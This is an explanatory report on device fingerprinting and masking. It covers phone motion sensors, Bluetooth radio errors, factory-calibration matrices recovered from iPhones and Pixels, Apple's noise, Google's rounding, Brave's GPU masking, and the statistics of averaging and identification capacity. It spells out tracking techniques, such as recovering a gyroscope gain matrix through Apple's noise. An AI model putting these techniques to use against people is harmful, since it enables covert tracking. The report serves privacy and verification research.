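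To measure how masking affects users, the researchers built a game in which the player tilts the phone to roll a ball through a maze. They collected data from 408 people. Players had to complete each of the five levels three times, once without masking, once with obfuscation and once with quantisation, in a random order that the researchers did not reveal. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on difficulty ratings, completion times or the number of restarts.

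The researchers acknowledged that this doesn't prove the masks were harmless. Players differed widely in skill and improved with practice, which could have hidden a small effect. But the result is plausible, because an offset of 1.5 m/s² makes a level phone appear tilted by about 9°, and a player can correct for that by holding it at a slightly different angle.

### A newer test in which masking barely worked

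In *Tiny Sensors, Big Threats* (2025), Sulbaran Fandino, Kouam and Rieck reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same masks. They recorded 42 phones in everyday surroundings, with participants completing sessions on different days. Each session covered a phone on a desk and in the hand, with and without sound, and while its owner walked. They divided the recordings into 1,200 ten-second segments and tested 12 kinds of classifier.

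The researchers' best classifier, again extra trees, identified unmasked phones with 92% accuracy. They then applied uniform noise, Laplace noise or quantisation, at strengths from a third to three times the original setting. They also drew new random values up to five times within a single fingerprint. Accuracy fell by at most three or four percentage points, and some stronger masks even raised it slightly.

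The masks changed the data. Sulbaran Fandino and colleagues compared the readings before and after masking using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a phone on a desk, the distance was 0.78 under uniform noise at the original strength and 0.99 under quantisation.

The results most likely differ because the default fingerprint in the 2025 study included the time between consecutive readings, which the earlier classifiers did not use as a separate stream. This timing alone was enough to identify phones with high accuracy. Noise and rounding change the values of the readings but not their arrival times, so a classifier trained on masked data could rely on the timing. As with sound in the laboratory tests, a mask's effect depends on the website's fingerprinting method.

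Sulbaran Fandino and colleagues gave a more general explanation, that existing masks don't target the physical source of the fingerprint. They did not publish a test of the masks with the timing removed, which would help settle the matter. *Smartphone Fingerprinting Via Motion Sensors* found that the browser, the battery and other running programs, as well as the sensor, affected how often readings arrived, so part of the 92% may reflect a phone's software and recent use. The 2025 study also did not strictly separate training and test data by session.

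The researchers also measured how well a fingerprint recorded in one setting works in another. A classifier trained on phones lying on desks was 94% accurate on other desk recordings, 58% on recordings from phones held in the hand and 43% on recordings made while walking. Training on all five settings raised accuracy to at least 95% in each. Increasing the number of phones from five to all 42 had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 100% to 88%. But the five phones were those with the most data, so part of that drop may come from having less training data per phone.

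### Recognising Bluetooth transmitters

A second set of tests used radio transmitters, and some compared a device with its own earlier record. Phones, watches and headphones regularly broadcast short Bluetooth messages so that other devices can find them. One iPhone sent 872 a minute. The messages carry an address that changes about every 15 minutes to prevent tracking, but the radio's manufacturing errors stay the same.

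Givehchian, Bhaskar and colleagues used three such errors in *Evaluating Physical-Layer BLE Location Tracking Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2022). The first, frequency offset, is the gap between the frequency a device should transmit on and the one its crystal produces. The other two arise because many Bluetooth chips build their signal from two components, called I and Q, that are a quarter of a cycle apart. I/Q offset is a constant error added to the signal, and I/Q imbalance is a mismatch between the components.

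Their program decoded a message, generated a perfect copy of it, and distorted the copy until it matched the signal received. The distortions needed were the fingerprint. From 50 messages they calculated a device's average fingerprint $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the errors vary from message to message. They then accepted a new fingerprint $x$ as the same device if

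$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

was below a threshold. This distance gives less weight to errors that fluctuate a lot. Averaging ten new messages was enough for a reliable measurement.

They tested the method on 162 strangers' devices in places such as coffee shops and a library. The table shows how often the method confused one device with another and how often an unaltered device failed to match its own record.

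| Errors used | False matches (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency offset | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| I/Q offset | 19.8 | 2.4 |
| I/Q imbalance | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| All three | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Devices varied widely around the averages. About 40% were never confused with any other, while a few matched as many as 10% of the others. In a larger set of 647 devices, the researchers divided the range of frequency and I/Q offsets into 2,500 cells and found that 47% of devices had a cell to themselves.

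A more useful test for a verifier involved 17 devices that the researchers controlled. They recorded each device in an office and measured it again two to seven days later in another building. On average, the devices failed to match their own records in 3.2% of ten-second intervals. Both places were air-conditioned, which probably helped. In a separate test, running a demanding game warmed a phone by 10 °C and shifted its frequency by 7 kHz, but its I/Q errors showed no relation to temperature.

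### Hiding a transmitter without losing the message

A Bluetooth mask has to leave the message readable. The standard requires receivers to tolerate a frequency error of up to 150 kHz in either direction, and Givehchian and colleagues suggested adding a random offset within that margin. The margin spans 300 kHz, and the cells they used to separate devices were about 1.3 kHz wide, so a device's frequency could shift across about 230 cells without exceeding the limit.

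*Practical Obfuscation of BLE Physical-Layer Fingerprints on Mobile Devices* (2024) presents such a defence. According to Communications of the ACM, it stays within the 150 kHz limit and changes the apparent fingerprint only when the device changes its address. To anyone listening, one device seems to disappear and another to arrive. Changing the fingerprint more often would weaken the defence, because a listener could average out the random offsets recorded under a single address.

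The trade site Hackster, in *A Multi-Layer Randomization Firmware Shows Promise in Protecting Against BLE Tracking Attacks*, reports that an attacker would have to observe a masked device for more than ten days to track it. With the original software, the attacker could reach the same accuracy in one minute. The defence requires only a software change on at least one widely used chip, but UC San Diego's *A Simple Firmware Update Completely Hides a Device’s Bluetooth Fingerprint* quotes Givehchian as saying that wide deployment would need the manufacturers' help.

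The chip used in the test, the Texas Instruments CC2640, may be unusually easy to hide. Givehchian and colleagues measured 20 chips of this type in their 2022 study and found almost no I/Q offset, because the chip builds its signal in a different way. Many phones do have an I/Q offset, and changing only the frequency would not remove it. That offset alone ruled out about four fifths of other devices, as the table above shows.

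### Being lost in a crowd and denying an identity

Most of these experiments measure how well masking hides a device among others, whereas a verifier compares a device only with its own record. Suppose a verifier accepts a Bluetooth device if its frequency is within 7 kHz of that record, which would allow for the heating seen in the game test. A random offset drawn uniformly from the 300 kHz margin would fall within the resulting 14 kHz window about 5% of the time, so a mask that made the device hard to track in a crowd would also make it fail about 95% of the verifier's checks.

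The 2022 Bluetooth study comes closest to what a verifier needs, because its false alarm rates measure how often honest devices fail to match their own records. None of the phone studies reports how often a masked phone fails to match its own record from before masking.

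## Noise and rounding in phones already sold

Researchers built the masks in these experiments and tested most of them on recorded data. Apple and Google later added masks to phones people already owned, because factory calibration had given many of those phones a nearly perfect fingerprint.

Zhang, Beresford and Sheret showed in *SensorID* (2019) that a website or an app could use a phone's sensor readings alone to work out the correction values that the manufacturer had stored in it. In *Factory Calibration Fingerprinting of Sensors*, they extended the work to more phones and tested Apple's response. Zhang and colleagues point out that Das and colleagues, who had calibrated phones by hand and recommended better factory calibration, overlooked the information that calibration itself could leak.

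### How a correct reading gives a phone away

A gyroscope's electronics convert each measurement into a whole number, or count. The phone then multiplies the count by the gain, the rate of rotation that one count represents. If the manufacturer has not calibrated the gain, the phone uses the nominal gain, a design value that is the same for every phone of that model. The true gain can differ from this value by up to 2%, which makes the readings slightly wrong. Factory calibration replaces the nominal gain with one that the manufacturer measured on that phone.

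Suppose the nominal gain is 0.0610 degrees per second per count, but one phone's true gain is 0.0615. When its gyroscope registers 160 counts, the phone is turning at 9.84 degrees per second. It reports 9.76 without calibration and the correct 9.84 with it. But every calibrated reading is a multiple of 0.0615, a number that few other phones share.

The spacing is also easier to observe than the original error. A website can find the spacing just by subtracting one reading from another, whereas it would have to know how fast the phone was really turning to notice that 9.76 is wrong.

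Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a Samsung Galaxy S8 and an iPhone X lying on a desk. On the Samsung, consecutive gyroscope readings always differed by a multiple of one constant, which meant the gain was uncalibrated. On the iPhone, each axis had its own spacing.

A full correction needs nine numbers because a sensor's three axes are never exactly perpendicular, so turning the phone around one axis slightly affects the readings on the other two. If $a$ is the list of three counts, $b$ the constant correction for offset and $G$ the three-by-three gain matrix, the phone reports

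$$o=G(a+b).$$

Subtracting one reading from the next removes the offset:

$$\Delta o=G\,\Delta a.$$

The observer sees $\Delta o$ and wants to know $G$. The useful fact is that $\Delta a$ contains only whole numbers.

### Nine numbers from an iPhone XS

The observer doesn't know $\Delta a$ either, but can guess it because the true gain is close to the nominal one. Dividing each difference by the nominal gain gives something near a whole number, which the program rounds. It then finds the matrix that best fits the rounded counts.

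The program starts with small differences because the error caused by a wrong gain grows with the count. If the true gain is 0.8% above the nominal one, a change of 5 counts looks like 5.04 and is clearly 5, but a change of 60 looks like 60.5 and could be 60 or 61. The program uses the small differences to improve its estimate of $G$, then uses that estimate to interpret larger ones. It discards any value that is still too far from a whole number.

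For one iPhone XS, Zhang and colleagues recovered this matrix, in units of 1/65,536 of a degree per second:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}4012&-36&-11\\11&4031&22\\-4&-25&4016\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows that when the count on the first axis rises by one, the three readings change by 4012, 11 and −4 units. With the nominal gain, they would change by 3998, 0 and 0. Subtracting 3998 from each diagonal number leaves the phone's fingerprint, which begins 14, −36, −11.

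These values are exact because Apple's motion coprocessor, the chip that handles sensor data in newer iPhones, stores the matrix in whole units. Before rounding, the program's estimate of the first entry was 4012.000000000001. Rounding helped the observer here by turning an estimate into an exact number, although it is supposed to hide small differences. An older iPhone 5 stored its matrix more precisely, and five attempts to measure one entry gave slightly different answers between −39.81 and −39.86.

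The program needed about 100 readings, which took half a second to collect and a hundredth of a second to process. It worked whether the phone was lying on a desk or held in someone's hand. If the phone was being shaken hard, the program detected that the matrix fitted badly and tried again. Browsers added a slowly changing correction to the readings, but subtracting neighbouring readings removed nearly all of it. Each of the matrix's nine numbers was then off by at most one.

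### From 870 devices to millions

Zhang and colleagues collected data from 870 iPhones and iPads, 795 through an app and 75 through a website. No two devices had the same gyroscope matrix. By contrast, a widely used program that identifies browsers by their fonts, graphics and settings gave the same fingerprint to 45 of the 135 iPhone 7s.

They also reanalysed the browser data that Das and colleagues had collected for *Every Move You Make*. In the earlier analysis, only 60% of the 85 iPhone 6s held in the hand had produced unique fingerprints. The new method correctly identified every iPhone and iPad in the data. The readings already contained the stronger fingerprint, but the earlier classifiers' features did not capture it.

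This makes old data a problem too, since anyone who stored a phone's readings could extract the matrix years later. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 100 popular websites sending motion-sensor readings to remote servers.

A sample of 870 devices can't show that a fingerprint is unique among millions, so the researchers estimated its entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. They fitted a normal distribution to each entry of the matrix and calculated

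$$H=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the entry equals the whole number $x$. They then added up the entries, leaving out two that were strongly correlated with others. For the iPhone 6S, the gyroscope gave about 42 bits. The magnetometer, which acts as the phone's compass and had its own correction matrix, gave another 25. Each bit doubles the number of fingerprints that the phones could have, so the total of 67 bits is vastly more than the 7.5 bits that Bojinov and colleagues estimated for an accelerometer's offset and gain.

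With an estimated 131 million iPhone 6S phones in use, the probability that any two shared a fingerprint was 0.0058%. This is an extrapolation from 127 phones and assumes that the entries are otherwise independent. Even with 57 bits instead of 67, the probability would be only about 6%.

Of 146 Android models from 11 companies, the researchers could confirm this fingerprint only in Google's Pixel phones, from the Pixel 2 onwards. Makers of cheap phones often skip thorough factory calibration because it is expensive. Among the Pixels, the phones with the most thorough calibration were the easiest to identify. On the Pixel 2 and 3, Google corrected only the three main entries of the accelerometer's matrix, which gave 12 to 14 bits of identifying information. On the Pixel 4, it corrected all nine entries for both the accelerometer and the gyroscope, which gave about 57 bits. That estimate is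 based on only 45 phones, but if it is right, there is a 97% chance that 100 million such phones would all have different fingerprints.

The fingerprint left by calibration was also far more stable than the sensors themselves. Zhang and colleagues saw no change in it on their test phones over 16 months, or after factory resets, system updates and changes of temperature. Temperature changes lowered Das and colleagues' scores because they affect the sensor itself, but the correction values are numbers stored in the phone's memory, and heat doesn't change them.

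### Choosing a defence

Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to Apple in August 2018 and to Google that December. *SensorID* discusses several remedies without recommending them. Recalibrating each phone from time to time would probably produce nearly the same matrix again, and the phone could still be tracked between recalibrations. Phones could require apps to ask for permission, but people tend to agree without thinking, and some apps have a good reason to use the sensors. Ending factory calibration would make the sensors less accurate and leave existing phones exposed.

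They proposed two ways to hide the spacing while keeping most of the accuracy. One was to add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each count before multiplying by the gain matrix. This would spread each count over a range exactly one count wide, so neighbouring ranges would meet and the steps would disappear. The other was to round the corrected readings to multiples of the nominal gain, which would give all phones of a model the same spacing. Rounding was easier because a browser could do it without the original counts.

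To defend against fingerprinting through motion sensors, Apple chose to add noise to the readings and Google chose to round them. Apple added the noise in iOS 12.2, which also stopped websites in Safari from reading the sensors by default. Later versions removed that access from WebKit, the software on which iPhone browsers run. Apple's notice, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2019-8541* (2019), warns that a malicious app might track users between installations but describes the remedy only as "improved motion sensor processing".

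### Recovering the matrix through Apple's noise

Apple declined to share the details, so Zhang and colleagues worked them out. They recorded a phone's gain matrix under the old software, installed the update and took 20,000 gyroscope readings while the phone lay on a desk. From the matrix, they could estimate what each reading would have been without noise, then subtract that estimate from the actual reading, leaving the noise.

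The noise was evenly distributed between −1997 and 1997 units, and the researchers found the same range on other Apple devices. Apple had added it to the corrected readings instead of the counts. That matters because one count is worth a different number of units on every phone. The noise covers 3,995 whole-number values, while one count on the iPhone XS was worth 4012, 4031 or 4016 units, depending on the axis. The ranges of noisy readings from neighbouring counts therefore did not quite meet, and the narrow gaps between them still depended on the phone's own matrix.

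A single second of data is too little to find those gaps. The researchers collected 50,000 readings and searched for the matrix that explained them best. For each candidate, their program estimated the counts, calculated the noise-free readings and took the difference $\delta$ from what the phone had actually reported. Apple's noise never exceeds 1997 units, so a larger difference means that the matrix or one of the estimated counts is wrong. The program penalised each reading by

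$$\sum_{\text{axes}}\max(|\delta|-1997,\,0)$$

and also checked whether the counts followed the bell-shaped distribution expected of a phone at rest.

The search began with the nominal gain and made random changes to the nine numbers. It kept every improvement and occasionally accepted a worse matrix, to avoid getting stuck on one that was better only than its immediate neighbours. After 3,383 rounds it converged on exactly the matrix the researchers had measured before the update. The method also worked on an iPhone X.

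Apple's noise raised the number of readings an observer needs from 100 to 50,000. The gyroscope delivers 200 a second, so the observer needs at least 4.2 minutes of data from a phone at rest. The search also takes so much computation that an app would be unlikely to run it on the phone. And because Apple had closed off web access to the gyroscope, the observer must persuade the owner to install an app.

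Zhang and colleagues concluded that the fix was imperfect but probably sufficient under most realistic assumptions about who is tracking the phone and what they can do. This seems right if the tracker is an advertiser who wants to recognise passing visitors. It's less reassuring if the tracker has an app that people use for long periods, since phones often lie still for more than four minutes. The researchers suggest picking out the stationary parts of a recording if the phone has moved, so it may not have to stay still the whole time.

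The researchers recovered the matrix from only two phones, which is enough to show that recovery is possible but too few to estimate how often it would succeed. They thought their own version of the noise would eventually fail in the same way, although the observer would need more readings. Better noise might last longer, but they warned that it could be harder to build into a phone and could make the sensors less useful.

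A verifier that checks the same AI chip for years would have much more time than any of these observers. The iPhone result shows why a mask's performance against a brief measurement is a poor guide to its performance against a long one, but it does not establish that more time would help with a chip.

Apple's noise was also much weaker than the obfuscation in the laboratory tests. It changed a gyroscope reading by at most 0.03 degrees per second, whereas the random offsets in those tests reached 5.7. Noise that small can blur the steps between readings, but it hardly affects any offset left after calibration.

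### Google's rounding and its cost in accuracy

Google's fix is easier to examine because Android's code is public. *Use resolution to round sensor event values* (Stange, 2020), a change by a Google engineer, stops sensors from giving apps finer readings than their stated resolution. The accompanying note lists protection against calibration fingerprinting as a reason. A revised version, available in OmniROM's *V2*, covers accelerometers, gyroscopes, magnetometers and many other sensors. It rounds readings to a quarter of the resolution so that rounding does not cancel the accuracy gained from calibrating the sensor during use.

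In June 2020 Stange halved the rounding step from a quarter of the sensor's resolution to an eighth. According to the note in OmniROM's *Requantize by resolution / 8*, the earlier rounding had made the error on calibrated sensors too high. The smaller step went into the development version of Android 11, according to e Foundation's *Merge "Requantize by resolution / 8" into rvc-dev*.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that Android 11 rounds to the nearest multiple of the nominal gain. If a manufacturer states the nominal gain as its sensor's resolution, the code rounds eight times more finely than that. Finer rounding preserves more of the benefit of calibration, but it may also preserve more of the fingerprint. The researchers tested Apple's noise in detail but reported no such test of Google's rounding, so it is less certain how well the rounding hides the fingerprint.

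Android can also give apps extra information about a sensor's calibration, but Google's Android 11 rules for phone manufacturers, in Android's *Sensors*, forbid them to include fixed factory values in it. Without that rule, an app might not have needed to analyse the sensor's readings to fingerprint a phone.

Neither company's fix changes the timing of the readings, which Sulbaran Fandino and colleagues still used to identify phones in 2025.

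### Brave's changes to GPU identifiers

The privacy-focused browser Brave now masks information about GPUs. Web pages use two interfaces, WebGL and WebGPU, to draw graphics with the computer's GPU, and both give pages details about the hardware. On one Apple laptop, WebGL identifies the GPU as an "Apple M5 Max". Sahib explains in *Brave improves protections against GPU fingerprinting* that tracking companies combine such details into an identifier. In a small survey of popular websites, Brave found that most sites using these interfaces used them only for fingerprinting.

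Brave began releasing its protections on 13 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Brave cuts three GPU fingerprinting signals in version 1.93 by default* (2026). The browser replaces the manufacturer and model names in WebGL with the same generic text for all users, and leaves the equivalent WebGPU fields empty. Websites need the list of optional graphics features to draw properly, so Brave instead makes random changes to that list, which differ for each website and each browsing session.

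None of this affects physical timing differences between GPUs. Sahib describes changes to names and lists, which identify a GPU's model and driver software but cannot distinguish two identical chips. The post mentions no change to how quickly a GPU finishes its work or how precisely a web page can measure that. *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) identifies GPUs through WebGL by how the hardware behaves, which a generic name would not change. Doty and Ritter (2025) make a similar point in *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications*, guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. They warn that the time taken by different operations can reveal what a GPU is capable of, even if the browser does not report it.

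They also expect uniform or empty values to work better than random ones in general. A uniform value makes a user look like everyone else with the same browser, and its effect is much easier to predict than that of randomisation. PPC Land adds that fraud-detection systems may flag a device as suspicious if it reports something different on every visit. Brave has published no figure for how much harder its users have become to identify.

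Brave's random changes have one advantage over Apple's noise. Apple's phones add a new random value to every reading, so each reading gives the observer more information. Brave keeps the altered list the same throughout a session on a given website, so repeated readings reveal no more than the first. An older version of Brave's *Fingerprinting Protections* recommended subtle noise against trackers that operate across the whole web, but offered a stricter mode for "highly determined attackers" who might use statistical methods. The stricter mode returned only random values and broke websites that needed the real ones.

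## Why repeated measurement weakens noise

Random noise hides a phone best from an observer who measures it once. An observer who knows that many readings came from the same phone can average them so that the random errors partly cancel. How fast they cancel depends on how often the phone picks new random values.

### Averaging readings and sessions

In the laboratory tests of obfuscation, a phone kept the same random values throughout a browsing session and picked new ones for the next. In a simplified version with only a random shift, reading $k$ of session $j$ along one axis of a phone lying flat is

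$$x_{jk}=v+s_j+e_{jk}.$$

Here $v$ is the average reading the phone would report without a mask. It includes the phone's constant error, so it contains the fingerprint. The shift $s_j$ stays the same for the whole session, and $e_{jk}$ is the sensor's ordinary noise, which changes with every reading.

Suppose an observer takes $n$ readings in each of $m$ sessions. The usual measure of random error is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Averaging the $n$ readings of one session divides the variance of the ordinary noise by $n$ but leaves the shift untouched, because every reading contains it. Averaging the $m$ session averages then divides everything by $m$:

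$$\text{error variance}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the shifts and $\sigma_e^2$ that of the ordinary noise.

Das and colleagues drew the accelerometer's offset evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s². An even distribution of width $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{12}$, which is 0.29 m/s² here. Averaging over 100 linked sessions reduces this to a tenth, 0.029 m/s². The table also includes ordinary noise, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². At 100 readings a second, 500 readings take five seconds.

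| Sessions | Readings in each | Standard deviation of the error (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.306 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.289 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.029 |

The observer gains a lot from additional sessions but almost nothing from a longer one. Apple's phones instead drew a new noise value for every reading, which puts the noise in the second term of the formula. Zhang and colleagues could therefore undo it with 50,000 readings from a phone that stayed on the desk.

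Two phones whose offsets differ by 0.2 m/s² are hard to tell apart after one masked session each, because 80% of the values that either phone could report could also come from the other. After 100 sessions each, that difference is about seven times the standard deviation of the error.

The real test also included a random gain between 0.95 and 1.05. When a phone at rest measures gravity, dividing 9.81 m/s² by this gain shifts the reading about as much as the random offset does. With both, the standard deviation is 0.40 m/s² for one session and 0.040 m/s² for the average of 100.

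When noise has hard limits, an observer can estimate $v$ more accurately than by averaging. If every shift lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then $v$ lies within 0.5 of both the highest and the lowest session values. The midpoint between those two values has a standard deviation of only 0.007 m/s² after 100 sessions, as long as the shift is the only noise that matters. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of this kind to reject any matrix that implied more noise than Apple ever added. Laplace noise has no such limits, so this method doesn't work against it.

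### What has to be true for averaging to work

The formula holds only if each session's shift is independent of the others. If every pair of shifts has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below 0.091 m/s², the value ten independent sessions would give, however many sessions the observer collects.

The shifts must also average zero, or the result settles on the wrong value. The random gain breaks this rule slightly, since dividing by numbers spread evenly between 0.95 and 1.05 raises the result by 0.08% on average. For a phone at rest that is 0.008 m/s², which hardly matters, and an observer who knows the range can subtract it. An unknown bias is worse, because the observer can estimate random error from how much the session averages differ, but an error common to all of them doesn't affect those differences.

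Finally, the observer needs an accurate enrolment record. If that record came from a single masked session, the session's shift stays in every later comparison, and the uncertainty remains at about 0.29 m/s² even if the new measurement is perfect. The observer can avoid this by recording the device before anyone masks it.

### Knowing which sessions to combine

A website can average 100 sessions from one phone only if it can first link those sessions to the same phone. Without a cookie or an account name, it would need the fingerprint to do that. Das and colleagues changed the random values between sessions to make repeat visits hard to recognise.

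Even a login gives a website limited help in recognising a phone that later visits anonymously. The website could collect 100 sessions while the owner is signed in and work out the phone's offset to within 0.029 m/s². But when an anonymous visitor arrives, the website has only one masked session to compare with that record, and that session's shift still has a standard deviation of 0.29 m/s².

A verifier has neither problem. In Tee and Happel's proposal, it knows which chip is meant to answer, so it can record every answer under that chip's identity and collect many before deciding. Averaging the answers helps only if they all came from the same device. If an operator swapped the device partway through, the average would combine measurements from two devices.

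### How many bits single out one phone

Measuring one trait precisely is of limited use if many phones share nearly the same value. Each bit of information in a fingerprint halves the number of candidates, so picking one device out of $N$ takes at least $\log_2 N$ bits. That is about 6.5 bits for the combined set of 93 laboratory and volunteer phones and about 16.6 bits for 100,000 phones.

This minimum would be enough only if every phone had a different fingerprint, but fingerprints arise at random during manufacturing. Seventeen bits allow 131,072 fingerprints. If 100,000 phones each had one of these at random, 53% would share theirs with at least one other phone. For a given phone to have a 99% chance of being unique, the fingerprint needs a little over 23 bits.

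One masked trait provides very little identifying information. Suppose the phones' true offsets were also spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². A single session with the random shift would provide about 0.7 bits about a phone's offset, and averaging 100 sessions would provide about 3 bits. Each further bit requires halving the error, which takes four times as many sessions. Reaching 17 bits from this one trait would take more than ten billion sessions, so an observer needs many different traits.

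The traits must also provide different information. If two features always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing, however precisely the observer measures it. For example, the mean, maximum and minimum of a sensor's readings all move when its offset changes. Das and colleagues computed 25 features from the accelerometer data, but their F-score levelled off after the best ten. They also warned that too many features can worsen recognition, because some are inaccurate or conflict with others. The gyroscope, however, had three separate streams and gave its best result with all 75 features.

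### The capacity of an identification system

*Biometric Search Codes* (Willems, 2014) presents a result on how many individuals a system can tell apart by measuring a given number of noisy features. O'Sullivan and Schmid published this result in 2002, and Willems, Kalker, Goseling and Linnartz published it in 2003. Both groups treated identification like sending a message over a noisy line. Each person's enrolled features are one possible message, the new measurement is a garbled copy, and the system has to work out which message the copy came from.

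The capacity $C$ is the number of bits of identity that each feature can deliver reliably. It equals the mutual information between the enrolled feature $X$ and the newly measured feature $Y$, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$C=I(X;Y).$$

With $k$ features, a system can distinguish about $2^{kC}$ individuals. Below this limit, using enough features can make the chance of a wrong answer arbitrarily small. Above it, identification cannot succeed with high probability (Tuncel, 2009, *Capacity/Storage Tradeoff in High-Dimensional Identification Systems*).

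The simplest case is a feature that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that comes out wrong with probability $q$. Its capacity is

$$C=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Willems uses $q=0.1$, which gives a capacity of 0.531 bits per feature. Picking out one of 100,000 phones would take at least 32 features, compared with 17 if the measurements were perfect. If the enrolled record also has an error rate of 10%, the record and the new measurement disagree on 18% of features, so the capacity drops to 0.32 bits per feature and the minimum rises to 52 features.

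The limit describes long fingerprints, and short ones can fail to identify individuals well below it. Willems simulated a system with 4,096 individuals and 23 binary features. Telling that many individuals apart takes 12 bits, or 0.522 per feature, which is just under the capacity at a 10% error rate. But at that error rate, three or more of the 23 features are wrong in 41% of measurements. In those cases, if the other 4,095 records are random, we would expect at least one of them to match the measurement as well as the right record does.

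Tuncel analysed the effect of compressing the system's records to save space. Some individuals that the full records would separate end up with the same compressed record. In the binary example with 10% errors, storing half a bit per feature instead of a full bit lowers the capacity from 0.53 to 0.30, even with the best possible compression. A phone that rounds its sensor readings also discards information, but before the observer receives anything.

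Capacity is useful for judging masks because it does not depend on the recognition program. *Performance prediction methodology for biometric systems* (2004) makes the general point that the distributions of the measurements limit the performance of any recognition system. The F-scores in the phone studies, by contrast, depend on the classifier used, and a better one would raise them.

### Checking one identity

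Verifying a claimed identity takes less information than searching for an unknown one. *The theoretical limits of biometry* (Candel, 2023) describes identity checks as widespread, but identification without any other clue as still unfinished.

In the accelerometer example, suppose a verifier accepts a phone if its measured offset is within 0.1 m/s² of the recorded value, and the phone's true offset is near zero. After one masked session, the right phone passes 20% of the time. If the verifier averages 100 sessions, it passes more than 99.9% of the time. About 20% of other phones would also pass, because their true offsets fall within the same window.

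Five independent traits of this quality would admit about one wrong phone in 3,000, and the right phone would still nearly always pass. That rate doesn't depend on how many phones the verifier has enrolled. However, a search through 100,000 records using these traits would return about 32 wrong matches alongside the right one.

### Spending a privacy budget

Under differential privacy, the standard behind the Laplace-noise test, a masked result is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to come from one phone as from another. Each new release of data uses up some of the privacy budget $\varepsilon$.

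Suppose a phone releases results in two sessions, with independent noise and the same $\varepsilon$ in each. The probability of seeing a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. Each can differ between phones by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the product can differ by up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$. After $m$ sessions, the factor can be up to $e^{m\varepsilon}$, and the phone has used $m\varepsilon$ of its privacy budget. Das and colleagues relied on this rule, called composition, within a single session when they divided their budget equally among twelve offsets and gains.

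The guaranteed protection disappears quickly as a tracker links more sessions. By the formula in Das's dissertation, a budget of 1 limits the chance of picking the right phone out of 93 to 3%. The limit rises to 18% if the tracker can link three sessions, 62% for five and 99.6% for ten. A tracker may do much worse than the limit, but after ten sessions the limit is too high to be a useful guarantee. Under more refined versions of the rule, the loss grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of sessions, if one accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails.

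A phone could instead divide a fixed budget among all its future sessions. Under the simple rule, making a budget of 6 last for 100 sessions would require Laplace noise 200 times as wide as the natural spread of each error, compared with twice as wide for one session. Das and colleagues found that noise had a negligible effect on their step counter only at budgets of 6 or more per session, so the counter would be useless long before the noise became that wide.

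Reusing the same random values consumes no more of the privacy budget, because repeating an answer reveals nothing new, but a website could then recognise the phone by those values.

NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines to help organisations assess claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. A similar promise about a masked phone means little without the number of linked sessions it covers.

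### Where the theory gives no answer

Calculating a capacity requires knowing how the features and their errors are distributed. Tuncel notes that the 2003 result assumes these statistics are known and constant. In Willems's version, every feature also comes independently from the same distribution, which does not describe a phone's mixture of means, maxima and spectral shapes.

With real data, the analyst must first choose a statistical model. *On estimating biometric capacity* (Odinaka, Lai and colleagues, 2010) used laser measurements of small vibrations from 285 people to calculate recognition rates under four sets of assumptions. The choice is harder for a masked device because the observer must also model the mask. The estimate above of more than ten billion sessions assumes that offsets and noise are both evenly distributed. It shows how slowly averaging adds bits, but it is not a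 forecast for any actual phone.

Drift also limits what averaging can achieve. The averaging formula treats $v$ as fixed, but collecting 100 sessions may take months, during which the sensor ages and the seasons change. The average then describes the phone's typical state over that period, which may differ from its state at enrolment. Shrinking the random error to 0.029 m/s² achieves little if the offset has moved by 0.1 m/s². Das and colleagues reported the effects of time and temperature as lower F-scores, which cannot be converted into a drift in m/s², so we can't tell from their data how many sessions would be worth combining.

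The formula also does not cover deliberate changes that are not independent noise. If a phone's software added 0.3 m/s² to every reading in every session, the average would settle 0.3 m/s² above the true value, and more sessions would reduce the random error but not this offset. The verifier would see a clear mismatch with the phone's record, but could not tell from the average alone whether a mask, a damaged sensor or a different phone had caused it.

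## Experiments that tell identical GPUs apart

GPUs of one design generally give the same answer to the same calculation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran one prompt through a small language model ten times on each of seven Nvidia products and compared the numbers inside the model. Repeated runs on the same product never differed. Two versions of the H100 also matched each other and the newer H200 exactly, while an A100, which has an older design, gave slightly different numbers. In this test, the numbers revealed a chip's design but could not have identified the individual chip.

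Researchers who want to identify a single chip therefore measure other things: what its memory contains when it powers on, how fast its parts work, which parts reach a shared counter first, and how long data takes to cross the chip.

### Memory contents and clock speeds

Static memory (SRAM), the fast kind inside a processor, stores each bit in a small circuit called a cell. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Small manufacturing differences bias many cells towards 0 or towards 1 each time. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read these start-up values from 17 Nvidia GTX 295 graphics processors.

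Readings of the same block of memory after different restarts differed in about 5% of the bits, while readings from different processors differed in 40% to 60%. Each block had about 131,000 readable bits, so roughly 6,500 bits differed between restarts and at least 52,000 between processors.

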